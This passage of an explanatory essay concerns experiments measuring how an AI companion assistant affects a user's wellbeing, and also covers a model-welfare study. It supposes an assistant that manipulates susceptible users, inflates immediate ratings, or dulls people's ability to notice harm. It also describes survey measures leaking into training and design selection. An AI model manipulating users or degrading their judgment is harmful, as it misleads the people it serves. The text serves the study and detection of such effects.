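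Other researchers object that the same process produces both a model and its welfare indicators, so developers can make the indicators agree. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare exists only insofar as it helps explain behaviour, so training that changes all the relevant dispositions together changes the functional welfare itself. This reply doesn't apply to the man, because all his scores could rise without making him any happier.

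With people, though, the company can wait for an influence on the ratings to wear off. If something makes the man rate generously on Tuesday, he can be asked a month later how that evening went. The company can also compare the assistant's effects with those of a pleasure it doesn't control, such as a visit from his sister. If her visit improves his sleep and his later opinion of the week, while the assistant raises only his immediate ratings, the two probably work differently.

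### What the procedure misses

A two-month study won't show a friendship fading over two years. Even a longer study could miss a slow decline. If the assistant lowered delayed endorsement by half a point each month, a comparison between two groups of 400 would take more than a year to show a drop larger than its margin of error. Small groups can also make rare harms hard to detect. If 2 percent of users are easy to manipulate, each group would include only about eight of them.

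Some harms don't show up in any answer, such as a false belief that the man never gives up. An assistant may also make people worse at noticing that something is wrong. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that an intervention to improve a model's welfare should not spoil its ability to register success and failure. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained their model towards a joyful persona, its frustration fell, but so did the share of planted errors it caught, from 41 percent to about 25 percent. The company can check for a similar effect in people during the week of duller conversation. If people rate that week as highly as the others, the company can no longer rely on their ratings to detect a bad week.

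Held-out measures can also leak into training. The man may tell his assistant that he gave it a poor review, and the company may later train on that conversation. An engineer may add predicted survey answers to the score because they seem useful. Even if the assistant never has access to the answers, they can influence its behavior when the company uses them to choose which version to release. Suppose the company tests 20 designs on 400 people each, and every design has a true endorsement rate of 60 percent. The best will appear to reach about 65 percent by luck. The company should therefore test the winner on new people, using at least one measure that played no part in the choice.
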